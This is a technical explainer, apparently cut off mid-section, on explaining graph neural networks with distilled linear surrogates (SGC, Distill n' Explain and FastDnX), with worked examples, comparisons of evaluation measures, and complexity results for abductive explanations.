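# Explaining graph neural networks through distilled surrogate models

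## What is a graph neural network, and why explain a surrogate instead?

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model that makes predictions about graphs, which consist of objects (nodes) and the links between them (edges). The nodes may be the atoms of a molecule, the members of a social network or the papers in a citation index. These models often predict well, but their predictions involve several rounds of arithmetic over many nodes, and the output doesn't show which nodes or links mattered. Explanation methods try to identify these afterwards, and most do so by running the trained network, or differentiating through it, many times.

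One way to reduce the computation needed to explain a network is distillation, which means training a second, simpler model on the network's outputs. Researchers then explain this simpler model, called a surrogate, instead of the network. But the surrogate can give the same answers as the network for different reasons. In that case, explaining the surrogate correctly still gives the wrong reasons for the network's answers.

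### Graphs, features and message passing

A standard example is Cora, a citation network of 2,708 papers and 5,429 citation links. Each paper has 1,433 features, which are numbers that record the words it contains. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, trained a network to sort these papers into seven classes, using labels for only 20 papers per class. This task is node classification, where each node gets its own label, whereas graph classification assigns a single label to the whole graph. MUTAG, a common graph classification dataset, holds 4,337 molecules, with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as edges. Each label records whether the molecule causes mutations in a certain bacterium.

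Two matrices are enough to store such a graph. The adjacency matrix A has a row and a column for every node, and a 1 wherever an edge joins two of them. The feature matrix X has a row for every node and a column for every feature.

Most graph neural networks work by message passing, which *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) breaks into three steps per layer. First, the layer computes a message for each pair of linked nodes from the nodes' current vectors. Then it aggregates the messages each node receives from its neighbours, for instance by summing them. Finally, it combines each node's aggregate with the node's own vector to produce a new vector, which goes into the next layer.

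The graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling is a compact version of this scheme. One layer is

H' = σ(Ã H W)

Here H holds the current node vectors, one per row, and in the first layer H is simply X. W is a matrix of weights, fixed by training and the same for all nodes, which recombines the entries of each vector. The function σ acts on every entry separately and is nonlinear; the usual choice, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. H' holds the new vectors. The neighbours come in through Ã, which is the adjacency matrix with a link added from every node to itself, rescaled by the number of neighbours:

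Ã = (D + I)^(−1/2) (A + I) (D + I)^(−1/2)

I is the identity matrix, and D is a diagonal matrix with each node's degree (its number of neighbours) on the diagonal. For two linked nodes with degrees dᵢ and dⱼ, the entry of Ã is 1/√((dᵢ + 1)(dⱼ + 1)), so a link to a node with many neighbours counts for less. Kipf and Welling chose this scaling because a simpler one can make the numbers explode or vanish as layers are added. (They write Â for the rescaled matrix and Ã for A + I, but later work on surrogates writes Ã for the rescaled matrix.) After the last layer, a softmax function turns each node's scores into class probabilities.

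In the path a–b–c, the nodes have degrees 1, 2 and 1. The row of Ã for a has entries 1/2 for a, 1/√6 (about 0.41) for b and 0 for c, so after one layer the vector of a depends only on a and b. After a second layer it also depends on c, through b, with a weight of 0.41 × 0.41, or about 0.17, ignoring W and σ. In general, a network with L layers can use only the nodes within L hops of the node it classifies. These nodes form that node's receptive field, and nothing outside it can belong in an explanation of the prediction.

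The receptive field narrows the search, but it can still contain thousands of nodes. The search is hard because of σ. Without it, one could split the final score into a sum with one term per node. But ReLU cuts off negative values, so the effect of one node on the score depends on what the other nodes contribute, and the score can't be split this way.

### What an explanation looks like, and what it costs

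An explanation of a prediction is usually a set of importance scores for nodes or edges, or a small subgraph made of the highest-scoring ones. For a molecule that the network classifies as mutagenic, a good explanation might be its NO₂ group. Since nobody knows in advance what a trained network relies on, researchers mostly test explanation methods on synthetic graphs. In BA-Shapes, which Ying and colleagues built, 80 five-node "houses" are attached to a random graph of 300 nodes. Each node's label gives its position in a house (top, middle or bottom) or marks it as outside every house. The expected explanation for a node in a house is the house itself, and a planted pattern like this is called a motif.

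Work on surrogates often uses the same three methods for comparison. One is GNNExplainer, by Ying and colleagues, which gives each edge in the receptive field an adjustable weight between 0 and 1. It tunes these weights by gradient descent so that the network still assigns a high probability to its original class, while a penalty on the sum of the weights pushes most of them towards zero. The edges that keep a high weight form the explanation. Trying every subgraph instead would be infeasible, because M edges allow 2^M of them. The taxonomic survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) lists GNNExplainer among the methods that need only inputs and outputs. That seems inconsistent with how it works, because each step of the descent needs a gradient, and computing the gradient means going back through every layer of the network. Each step therefore takes more computation in a deeper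 network. The tuned weights also explain only one prediction, so the descent has to start again for the next node.

PGExplainer removes part of this repetition. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, train one small auxiliary network that scores edges for all predictions. To score an edge, it uses the vectors that the original network has computed for the edge's two endpoints and for the node being explained. After training, explaining a new prediction takes time proportional to the number of edges, while GNNExplainer takes that time multiplied by the number of tuning rounds. Luo and colleagues measured speed-ups of up to 108 times. However, PGExplainer needs deeper access to the original network. Training the auxiliary network requires gradients through the original one, and both training and use require its hidden activations, which the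 owner of a commercial model may well not share.

PGMExplainer, by contrast, needs only the model's outputs. Vu and Thai (2020), in *PGM-Explainer*, pick nodes at random, replace their features with the average over all nodes, and record whether the prediction changes noticeably. They repeat this between 400 and 4,000 times, depending on the dataset. Statistical tests discard the nodes that seem unrelated to the target, and a search procedure fits a Bayesian network, a diagram of conditional probabilities, to the rest. In one of their examples, the estimated chance that a node receives its predicted class rises from 47.2 percent to 65.8 percent once the state of one particular neighbour is known. Such a dependence is more informative than a score alone, but it is slow to learn. Pereira, Nascimento and colleagues (2023), in *Distill n' Explain*, left PGMExplainer out of their tests on Pubmed,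 a citation network of 19,717 papers, because one explanation could take up to an hour on their hardware.

### Distilling to deploy and distilling to explain

Distillation was in use before it was applied to explanation, usually to produce a model that takes less compute to run. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) traces the idea to 2006 work that fitted a small model to the predictions of a large ensemble. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the technique its familiar form, in which a small model, the student, learns from the full class probabilities of a large one, the teacher. These probabilities carry more information than the top class alone. For example, a teacher that recognises a picture of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one many times larger than that of "carrot".

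To make such small differences count in training, Hinton and colleagues divide the teacher's raw scores by a temperature T before the softmax. With raw scores of 5, 1 and −2 for car, truck and carrot, the probabilities are about 0.981, 0.018 and 0.001 at T = 1, and about 0.59, 0.26 and 0.15 at T = 5. The student uses the same temperature during training and T = 1 afterwards. On handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors, and a smaller network trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large network's softened probabilities, it made 74.

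For deployment that is a success, and error counts are the right thing to report. Someone who wants to explain the large network needs to know how often the two networks agree, because the 67 errors and the 74 errors may fall on different digits. A surrogate has to reproduce the original network's mistakes too, and these are often the predictions that most need explaining. Hinton and colleagues found it helpful to train the student partly on the true labels, so that where it could not match the teacher it erred towards the correct answer. Doing this with a surrogate would make it less faithful to the network it is meant to explain.

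The two purposes also need different kinds of student. The digit student was still a neural network, with two hidden layers of 800 units each, and was no easier to read than its teacher. A surrogate for explanation has to be something a person or a simple procedure can inspect, such as a linear model, a decision tree, a set of rules or an equation. Its speed matters mostly because the explanation procedure will run on it.

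Distillation also needs less access than most explainers. Like PGMExplainer, it can work from the original network's outputs alone. Some variants also align the student's hidden layers with the teacher's, which gives a richer training signal but requires internal access. In either case, the match holds, at best, for inputs like those used in training. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the digits used to train a student to match its teacher. The student misclassified 133 of the 1,010 test threes, though it classified 98.6 percent of them correctly after they adjusted a single parameter. It had learned most of how the teacher treats threes from the other digits, but not well enough to assume that the two models match on inputs missing from training.

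### Local and global surrogates

A surrogate can imitate the network only near a single prediction. Heidari, Taslakian and Rabusseau (2023), in *Explaining Graph Neural Networks Using Interpretable Local Surrogates*, fit a new surrogate around each prediction. They add small random noise to the features of all nodes in the receptive field, run the network on the noisy copy and record the probability of the class in question. After many such runs, they fit a linear function from the features to that probability, using the features of at most K nodes, and those nodes are the explanation. PGMExplainer's Bayesian network is also a local surrogate, though not a linear one.

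The linear function ignores the edges. It can still pick out the right nodes because the network carries the noise along the edges, and a node whose noise reaches the output must be one that the network uses. On six synthetic node-classification benchmarks, the method recovered between 90.0 and 99.7 percent of the motif nodes. Heidari and colleagues also tried a much cruder test, which slightly changes the features of one node at a time and measures how much the output changes. It came within one percentage point of the local surrogate on five of the six benchmarks and beat it on three, so these benchmarks give little reason to think that the fitted model adds much to a sensitivity check. On a harder task, where the label of a whole graph depended on whether it contained a house or a wheel, the local surrogate recovered only 44.3 percent of the motif nodes.

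A global surrogate is fitted once, for all predictions. Distill n' Explain, by Pereira and colleagues, is a global method that uses a linear graph model. Heidari and colleagues object that a global method must distil the network on every node of the graph even to explain a single prediction, whereas the computation for a local surrogate depends only on the size of the receptive field. They are right about a single prediction, but a local method must repeat its noisy runs and its fit at every node, while a global method distils once and then only has to extract each explanation from a simple model. If distillation takes F units of computation, each global explanation g and each local one c, the global method needs less computation in total once the number of predictions exceeds F/(c − g), provided that g is smaller than c.

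A global surrogate also requires a stronger assumption, because many functions that are close to linear near one input are far from linear across a whole dataset. A simple model fitted to the whole dataset may therefore fit badly around the input someone wants explained.

### Agreement, explanation accuracy and fidelity-minus

A surrogate's success thus depends partly on how well it imitates the original model and partly on how good its explanations are. Three commonly used measures assess different things.

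Agreement is the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the original network predict the same class. It doesn't use the true labels or any explanation. Explanation accuracy is the share of the known motif that a method recovers. For example, if the motif is a house with five nodes and the method returns four of them, its explanation accuracy is 80 percent. Fidelity-minus is the original network's accuracy on the full graphs minus its accuracy when given only the nodes and edges in the explanations. A value near zero means that the network does about as well with the explanations alone as with the full graphs.

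Suppose a network classifies 90 of 100 house nodes correctly, and a surrogate predicts the same class as the network on 95 of the 100. Two explainers, P and Q, use this surrogate and return five nodes per prediction. On average, two of P's five nodes are in the house, but the network still classifies 88 of the 100 nodes correctly when given only P's selection. Q always returns the complete house, but the network classifies only 30 correctly when given only those nodes.

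| Measure | What it compares | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Classes from the surrogate and from the original network | 95% | 95% |
| Explanation accuracy | Returned nodes and the planted motif | 40% | 100% |
| Fidelity-minus | The original network's accuracy on the full graph and on the explanation alone | 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02 | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 |

P scores poorly on explanation accuracy and very well on fidelity-minus, while Q does the reverse. Neither result is necessarily an error. A network can learn to classify house nodes from two corners and a well-connected neighbour outside the house, in which case P describes the network better than the benchmark's answer key does. Vu and Thai noticed something similar on some of their synthetic graphs, where the network could determine a node's role without the whole motif.

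"Fidelity" can mean almost any of these quantities, depending on the paper. Some papers on surrogates use it for agreement, but Pereira and colleagues call agreement "distillation accuracy" and use "fidelity" for fidelity-minus. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) uses it for how close the predictions on the explanation are to those on the full graph. The experimental survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) uses it for the drop in predicted probability after the explanation is deleted from the graph, and calls the test that keeps only the explanation "inverse fidelity". The taxonomic survey of 2020 uses Fidelity+ for deleting the explanation and Fidelity− for keeping it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) reverses the signs. Its Fidelity+ starts from nothing and adds the most important elements first, while its Fidelity−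 removes elements.

Papers also define explanation accuracy differently. Pereira and colleagues and Heidari and colleagues count nodes, while Luo and colleagues score edges by AUC, the chance that a random motif edge ranks above a random edge from outside the motif. Results can differ even under the same definition. Vu and Thai ran GNNExplainer's public code with its default settings and got 72.9 percent on their first synthetic dataset, compared with the 92.5 percent they quote from the original paper.

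Real experiments also show that a surrogate can score lower on agreement with the GNN and still score high on explanation accuracy. On BA-Community, which joins two BA-Shapes graphs, the linear surrogate of Pereira and colleagues agreed with a GCN on only 86.6 percent of nodes, the lowest figure among their eight datasets. Yet the faster of their two methods for extracting explanations from the surrogate reached an explanation accuracy of 95.4 percent, ahead of GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and PGMExplainer. The surrogate often confused the positions within a house but almost always classified the nodes outside the houses correctly, and explanation accuracy on this benchmark depends only on distinguishing house nodes from the rest.

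On Tree-Cycles, a binary tree with six-node rings attached, PGMExplainer had the highest explanation accuracy of all the methods, 94.1 percent, and a fidelity-minus of −0.677. Distill n' Explain had an explanation accuracy of 83.3 percent and a fidelity-minus of −0.230. A negative fidelity-minus means that the network does better on the explanation than on the full graph. The network can hardly have improved this much, because the GCN already classified 97.8 percent of the nodes correctly and had only about two points left to gain. The published table may have the sign reversed, or the test may have used other nodes. If only the sign is wrong, Distill n' Explain did better than PGMExplainer on fidelity-minus, because its value is closer to zero, but worse on explanation accuracy.

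## How is a network distilled into a linear surrogate and explained through it?

Distill n' Explain (DnX), the global method in the comparisons above, first trains a linear graph model to reproduce the original network's class probabilities on every node. It then scores the nodes in a prediction's receptive field by their influence on the linear model's output. DnX does this by solving a small optimisation problem for each prediction, while a faster variant, FastDnX, uses a formula. The distillation and the optimisation problem come from a 2022 method called ConveX. The 2023 paper by Pereira and colleagues introduced FastDnX and a bound that ties the quality of the explanations to the distillation error.

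### From the GCN to a linear model

The linear model is the simple graph convolution, or SGC. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks* as the linear model that could have preceded the GCN if graph learning had developed from simple to complex. They suspected that most of the GCN's benefit came from averaging over neighbours, and that the nonlinearity σ between layers could be removed.

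A two-layer GCN computes

softmax(Ã σ(Ã X W₁) W₂)

Deleting σ leaves softmax(Ã Ã X W₁ W₂). The two copies of Ã multiply X from the left and mix nodes, while the weight matrices multiply it from the right and mix features, so each pair can be merged. Ã times Ã is Ã², and W₁ times W₂ is just another matrix, Θ. The same steps for L layers give the SGC:

softmax(Ã^L X Θ)

Θ has one row per feature and one column per class, so on Cora it has 1,433 × 7 = 10,031 entries. The softmax stays because it never changes which class has the highest score. Its input scores, called logits, are linear in the node features.

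Removing σ doesn't shrink the receptive field. Entry (i, j) of Ã^L sums over all L-step walks between nodes i and j, where a step may follow a self-loop and stay in place, so it is zero exactly when j is more than L hops from i. We call this entry the propagation weight of j for i.

Ã^L X has no learned parameters, so one can compute it once and store it. The remaining model is ordinary logistic regression on the averaged features. Its training problem is convex, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. On Reddit, a graph of 233,000 nodes, Wu and colleagues' optimiser converged in two steps.

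The loss of accuracy was small. In their experiments, SGC classified 81.0 percent of test nodes correctly on Cora, 71.9 percent on Citeseer (another citation network) and 78.9 percent on Pubmed, compared with 81.4, 70.9 and 79.0 percent for their GCN. These results make SGC a plausible surrogate, but they don't show that it can imitate a particular GCN. With error rates of 19.0 and 18.6 percent on Cora, the two models could disagree on as many as 37.6 percent of the test nodes if they never err on the same one.

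SGC also uses fixed propagation weights, which are the same for every feature and class and can't be changed by training. Wu and colleagues describe the result as a low-pass filter. They break each feature down into patterns over the graph, each with a frequency λ between 0 and about 1.5 on Cora, and show that L rounds of averaging multiply a pattern by (1 − λ)^L. With L = 2, the smoothest pattern keeps its full strength, a pattern with λ = 1 disappears, and one with λ = 1.5, which changes sharply between neighbours, keeps a quarter. So if a network classifies a node by how much it differs from its neighbours, it relies on patterns that SGC weakens. This matters less for a GCN, which averages in the same way, than for architectures that treat a node's own vector separately from its neighbours'.

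### Fitting the surrogate to the network's outputs

Pereira and colleagues turn SGC into a surrogate by fitting Θ to the original network's probabilities instead of the true labels. The fit doesn't reuse the original network's weights, so Θ generally differs from the matrix one would get by deleting σ from the trained GCN and multiplying its weight matrices together.

Write yᵢₖ for the probability that the original network gives to class k at node i, and qᵢₖ for the surrogate's. The loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two, summed over all nodes and classes:

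Σᵢ Σₖ yᵢₖ log(yᵢₖ / qᵢₖ)

The loss is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose the original network gives three classes the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at some node. A surrogate with 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.027 there, and one with 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.373. The first surrogate's loss is positive even though it predicts the same class as the network, so fitting continues to move its probabilities closer to the network's.

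This loss is the reason DnX can treat the original network as a black box. Its gradient with respect to Θ is

(Ã^L X)ᵀ (Q − Y)

where Y and Q are the tables of the two models' probabilities, with a row per node. Y is a table of fixed numbers, which a single run of the original network over the graph can fill. After that the network plays no further part. Training never differentiates through it, reads its hidden vectors or depends on its architecture, and Pereira and colleagues applied the same procedure to a GCN and to three other kinds of graph network. For each they trained the surrogate on the predictions for all nodes, which took less than a minute per dataset. A user does need the graph and its features, and also the class probabilities. A service that returned only the top class would still allow a fit, but a poorer one.

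The original network's depth does matter when choosing L, the surrogate's number of layers. Pereira and colleagues used three layers to imitate networks with three layers. If L is too small, some nodes that the original network uses get a score of zero because they lie outside the surrogate's receptive field. If L is too large, nodes that can't affect the original prediction may get high scores. Someone who doesn't know the depth can find it with a few extra queries, by changing the features of nodes at increasing distances and noting where the output stops changing.

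### Masks that sum to one

With the surrogate in hand, its logits for a node i split into one term per node. Let aⱼ be the propagation weight of node j for i, and Xⱼ the features of j. The contribution of node j is

cⱼ = aⱼ Xⱼ Θ

Each contribution is a row of numbers, one for each class. The logits Z of node i are the sum of all the contributions, plus a bias b if the model has one. Each contribution splits into one term per feature. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) describes each term's weight as a structural factor, aⱼ, times a semantic factor, the entry of Θ for that feature and class.

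DnX looks for a mask, a number eⱼ for each node, under which the weighted contributions come close to the full sum. In its first form the mask contains only zeros and ones, and the problem is to minimise

‖Σⱼ eⱼcⱼ − Σⱼ cⱼ‖²

As stated, this formulation doesn't give a useful explanation, because the mask that keeps every node always brings the expression to exactly zero and there is no penalty for including unnecessary nodes. Searching over masks of zeros and ones is also as infeasible as trying every subgraph. Pereira and colleagues deal with both difficulties by allowing the entries to be any non-negative numbers that add up to one. The all-ones mask adds up to n, so it is no longer allowed unless the receptive field is a single node, and putting more weight on one node now leaves less for the others.

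The new problem is convex because the masked logits are linear in the mask, the squared length of a linear function is convex, and a mixture of two allowed masks is also allowed. Any local minimum is therefore a global one. The problem also involves only the surrogate, so it gets no harder when the original network is deeper or more irregular. GNNExplainer has no such guarantee because its descent runs through the original network.

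Because the constraint makes the weights add up to one, the mask produces a weighted average of the contributions, while the target is their sum. The paper doesn't discuss this mismatch. If ten nodes each contribute 0.2 to a single logit, the target is 2, but every allowed mask produces 0.2, so all masks are equally far from reproducing the prediction. The program therefore finds the weighted average nearest to the total, rather than a small set of nodes that preserves the output, which was the original aim. When most contributions point in the same direction, the largest ones dominate that average, and the weights can still be used to rank the nodes.

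Pereira and colleagues implement the mask as the softmax of unconstrained numbers, which they optimize by gradient descent. This satisfies the constraint automatically, but a softmax never returns an exact zero. If the best mask contains zeros, gradient descent approaches it but never reaches it.

### FastDnX

FastDnX skips the optimisation and scores node j by the dot product of its contribution with the total:

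sⱼ = cⱼ · (Z − b) = aⱼ Xⱼ Θ (Z − b)ᵀ

The formula in the paper uses i for both the explained node and the scored node; the conference poster by Pereira and colleagues uses the correct indices. They call the score a scalar projection of the contribution onto the total. Strictly, a scalar projection would also divide by the length of Z − b, but that length is the same for every j, so omitting it doesn't affect the ranking.

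With a single logit, the formula multiplies each node's contribution by the total. When the total is negative, the nodes that push it down are responsible for the prediction, and the product gives them positive scores. With several classes, a node gets a high score if it raises the positive logits and lowers the negative ones. The scores of all nodes add up to the squared length of Z − b.

At the all-zeros mask, the slope of the convex DnX objective in the direction of node j is −2 cⱼ · (Z − b), which is −2 times the node's FastDnX score. FastDnX therefore ranks nodes by how fast the error would begin to fall as each one is added to an empty mask. It doesn't account for the fact that two nodes may make similar contributions, so that the second reduces the error less once the first is included.

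### A three-node example

Suppose we want to explain the prediction for node 1 in the same three-node path, now numbered 1–2–3, with L = 2. Suppose also that the surrogate has a single logit and no bias, and that the products XⱼΘ are 1, −1 and 3.

Row 1 of Ã is (1/2, 1/√6, 0). Multiplying it by Ã gives row 1 of Ã², whose entries are the propagation weights. The weight for node 1 is 1/4 + 1/6, where 1/4 comes from the walk that stays at node 1 for two steps and 1/6 from the walk that goes to node 2 and back. The weight for node 3 is 1/6, because the only two-step walk between nodes 1 and 3 goes through node 2.

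| Node | Propagation weight aⱼ | Value XⱼΘ | Contribution cⱼ | FastDnX score | Best DnX mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.417 | 1 | 0.417 | 0.240 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.340 | −1 | −0.340 | −0.196 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.167 | 3 | 0.500 | 0.288 | 1 |

The contributions add up to a logit of 0.576 (the rounded figures in the table give 0.577), and multiplying each contribution by this total gives the FastDnX scores. Node 3 ranks first, then node 1, and node 2 has a negative score because it lowers the logit. Propagation weight alone would rank node 1 first and node 3 last, since node 3 is farthest away, but node 3's value of 3 is large enough to outweigh the distance.

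For the convex program, the masked logit is 0.417e₁ − 0.340e₂ + 0.500e₃. With weights that add up to one, this can't exceed 0.500, which is below the target of 0.576. The best mask therefore puts all its weight on node 3. Node 1 contributes almost as much but ties with node 2 at zero, so the mask can't identify the two most important nodes. The FastDnX scores separate nodes 1 and 2 clearly.

### When the best mask is not unique

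In this example only one mask is optimal, but convexity doesn't guarantee that. To prove convexity, Pereira and colleagues write the objective as a quadratic form in the mask, ½ eᵀQe plus linear and constant terms, with Q = PᵀP. The objective is convex because eᵀQe is the squared length of Pe, which is never negative. But P has only one row per class, so the rank of Q is at most the number of classes. With 50 nodes in the receptive field and two classes, the mask can change in at least 48 independent directions without affecting the masked logits. Requiring the weights to add up to one removes at most one of these directions.

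A small change to the example produces a tie between masks. If the value of node 2 is −2 instead of −1, the contributions become 0.417, −0.680 and 0.500, and the total falls to 0.236, which a weighted average of the contributions can now equal. The masks (0.836, 0.164, 0) and (0, 0.223, 0.777) both reproduce this total exactly, as does any mixture of the two. Node 1 has the most weight in the first mask and none in the second, while the opposite is true of node 3. Both masks also give positive weight to node 2, which works against the prediction, because its negative contribution brings the average down to the target.

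More generally, Carathéodory's theorem on convex sets implies that there is always an optimal mask that uses at most C + 1 nodes. Tree-Cycles has two classes and motifs of six nodes, so an optimal mask there needs at most three nodes and may leave half of the ring at zero. A ranking of the whole ring can then depend on where the gradient descent starts and stops. The published results show signs of this. Over ten runs with the surrogate held fixed, DnX's explanation accuracy on the synthetic datasets had standard deviations of up to 0.4 percentage points, while FastDnX returned the same scores every time. This variation is small, but averages over many nodes can hide larger changes in single explanations. Some of the variation may also come from descents that stopped early.

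FastDnX always gives the same scores for a given Θ, but distillation doesn't fully determine Θ. Adding the same amount to all logits doesn't change the softmax output, so adding the same vector to every column of Θ can change the nodes' contributions but not the predicted probabilities. Suppose two nodes contribute (2, 0) and (1, −1.5) to the logits of two classes. The total is (3, −1.5), and the FastDnX scores are 6 and 5.25. Suppose we then add the same weight to both classes for a feature that only the second node has, so that its contribution becomes (2, −0.5). The total becomes (4, −0.5) and the scores become 8 and 8.25. This reverses the ranking, although the two surrogates give identical probabilities on every input.

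The convex program compares the same logits and has the same problem. The resulting version of Θ depends on the starting values and on a slight penalty for large weights, neither of which is related to the original network. Subtracting each contribution's average over the classes from that contribution would remove the ambiguity. In the example, both versions would then give the nodes scores of 4.5 and 5.625, ranking the second node first.

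### Nodes, features and edges

A DnX mask scales down the features Xⱼ of node j. Unlike deleting the node or one of its edges, this leaves its links in place, so other nodes can still pass information through it. In the original three-node example, setting the features of node 3 to zero lowers the logit from 0.576 to 0.076, a drop equal to its contribution of 0.500. Cutting the edge between nodes 2 and 3 instead lowers the logit to 0. Node 2 then has one neighbour fewer, which changes the rescaling in Ã and therefore the propagation weights of nodes 1 and 2.

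SGC is thus linear in the features but not in the edges. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) notes that the outputs of linear graph networks in general can depend nonlinearly on the weight of an edge. This happens because the same edge can take part in several layers. If each edge has a separate weight in each layer, the output is linear in each weight when the others are held fixed, and the gradient for an edge in a layer equals the effect of removing the edge from that layer. On the path, the features of node 3 reach node 1 over edge 2–3 in the first layer and edge 1–2 in the second, so both edges would get credit for node 3's contribution.

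When Pereira and colleagues need edge scores for a comparison, they use a simpler conversion that adds the scores of an edge's two endpoints. With the FastDnX scores above, edge 2–3 gets 0.092 and edge 1–2 gets 0.044. The positive score for edge 1–2 is misleading, because cutting that edge would leave node 1 with only its own features and raise the logit to 1. Edge scores from DnX are best read as a rough summary of the node scores.

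### Whole graphs and stronger linear models

SGC is much weaker at predictions about whole graphs. Wu and colleagues replaced the GCN layers of a graph classifier with SGC and got 71.0 percent accuracy on NCI1, a set of chemical compounds, and 76.2 percent on COLLAB, a set of collaboration networks. That was on par with the GCN version but, by their own account, far behind the graph isomorphism network (GIN), an architecture designed to tell more graphs apart. On QM8, a quantum chemistry dataset, SGC's average error was 0.03, against 0.01 for two more advanced models. Pereira and colleagues therefore don't expect DnX or FastDnX to explain whole-graph predictions without changes.

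Part of the difficulty is that a linear model can only add up its nodes' contributions. Suppose a graph belongs to a class if it contains a house or a wheel, but not both. Even a linear model that detected each motif perfectly could not express this rule as a sum, because each motif would have to raise the score when it is alone and lower it when the other is present.

For harder tasks, Pereira and colleagues suggest more powerful linear models that use several kinds of averaging or have connections that carry the original features past many rounds of averaging. One such model would give each power of Ã its own weights and use the logits XΘ₀ + ÃXΘ₁ + … + Ã^L XΘ_L. It could represent the difference between a node and its neighbours, which SGC weakens. It would still be linear in X, so the split into contributions, the convex program and FastDnX would still apply, but it could not represent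 the rule about houses and wheels.

Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2022) built a linear model of this stronger kind, SlimG, which keeps a linear decision function and takes 32 seconds on a graph with millions of nodes. But nobody appears to have replaced SGC in DnX with SlimG or a similar model. Even the newest work in this line, by Cavalcante and Rocha, explains plain SGC models. They note that their method could be extended to other networks by first distilling them into an SGC, which would add another approximation.

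Other recent work has moved away from linear surrogates. *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) addresses a weakness of explainers like GNNExplainer, which mask edges with fractional weights even though the network was trained only on whole edges. Its method, STORE, trains a surrogate on graphs with randomly re-weighted edges so that the surrogate's outputs and gradients remain meaningful under such masks. This surrogate is still a neural network that needs its own explainer, so STORE addresses the reliability of masking but not the amount of computation it takes.

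*B-cos GNNs* (2026) uses no surrogate. It builds a graph network from components that together multiply each input by a matrix that depends on that input. As in FastDnX, the output splits into one contribution per node, which can be used to rank the nodes, but here the contributions describe the network that made the prediction, so there is no distillation error. The network must have this design from the start, so the method cannot explain a conventional network that is already trained.

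## Which explanations with guarantees become cheap to compute on a linear surrogate?

DnX and FastDnX rank nodes by their influence on a prediction, but a ranking doesn't show how many of the top nodes are enough to guarantee the predicted class. An abductive explanation is a set of inputs whose values guarantee the predicted class, whatever values the other inputs take. The set is minimal, so removing any input from it would break the guarantee. Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, give the example of a network that predicts flu for a 40-year-old patient who weighs 70 kg, sneezes and has a headache. If the sneezing and the headache form an abductive explanation, the network predicts flu for every patient with both symptoms, at any age and weight.

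### The cost for neural networks

Checking whether a set of input values fixes the prediction means checking that no combination of values for the remaining inputs changes it, and 30 yes-or-no inputs have about a billion combinations. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proves that this check is coNP-complete for feed-forward networks with ReLU. Most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can solve such problems in polynomial time. Finding a smallest explanation is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which is probably harder. For a single linear unit, both problems can be solved in polynomial time.

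The hardness carries over to graph neural networks, because a GCN with bias terms is an ordinary feed-forward network when the graph has a single node. Explanations may also have to hold across different graphs. In *A Logic for Reasoning about Aggregate-Combine Graph Neural Networks*, Nunn, Sälzer and colleagues (2024) imagine a network that recommends users of a social network. They ask whether it recommends a user because the user has a musician friend and at most a third of the user's friends play the tuba. To answer such questions, they translate the network into a logical formula. Deciding whether a formula of this kind can be true is PSPACE-complete, and PSPACE contains both of the classes above. *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete* (2025) shows that verification is also PSPACE-complete for networks that store numbers with limited precision.

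One can find a minimal explanation by freeing the inputs one at a time and using a solver to check whether the class can now change. According to *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018), the number of solver calls grows only linearly with the number of inputs, but each call can take exponential time. When Gomes and colleagues ran this method on 20 images of handwritten digits and a network with six layers of eight neurons, it took 9,171 seconds, or more than seven minutes per image. They reduced the total to 2,513 seconds by first computing rough bounds on each neuron, which often make a solver call unnecessary, but that is still two minutes per image for a tiny network. *FAME* (2026) also relies on bounds and can handle a ResNet, a much deeper image network, but its explanations may include inputs that aren't needed.

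### Linear classifiers

In a linear classifier, each input affects the score separately, so the worst combination of values sets each input to its worst value. *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2020) uses this to find a smallest explanation for a two-class classifier in little more time than it takes to sort the inputs.

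In an example from Marques-Silva and colleagues, a model predicts whether a radio listener is young from whether the listener likes each of four stations. A positive score means "young", and one listener scores 2.56. Changing the answers for stations 1 to 4 could lower that score by at most 6.43, 5.90, 0 and 2.49 respectively. If the answers for stations 1 and 2 stay fixed, the other two can lower the score by only 2.49, so it stays positive and those two answers are enough to guarantee the prediction. In general, the method fixes inputs one at a time, starting with those that could lower the score most, until the rest can no longer bring it down to zero. Marques-Silva and colleagues also list all minimal explanations, with only polynomial time between one and the next.

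With more than two classes, the predicted class has to score higher than every other class. An input may matter a lot in the comparison with one class and very little in the comparison with another, so no single sorted order of inputs is right for every comparison. Deleting inputs one at a time still produces a minimal explanation, though not necessarily a smallest one.

### Explaining an SGC by deletion

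Cavalcante and Rocha apply deletion to the SGC, whose logits are linear in the node features. Their method, AXSGC, works with node-feature pairs (u, j), such as a particular word j in a neighbouring paper u. It assumes that every feature is 0 or 1. For an explained node v, the candidate set C_v contains the pairs in v's receptive field whose feature is 1.

Let c be the predicted class and c′ a rival. Each candidate pair adds the following amount to the lead of c over c′:

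δ = aᵤ (Θⱼ,c − Θⱼ,c′)

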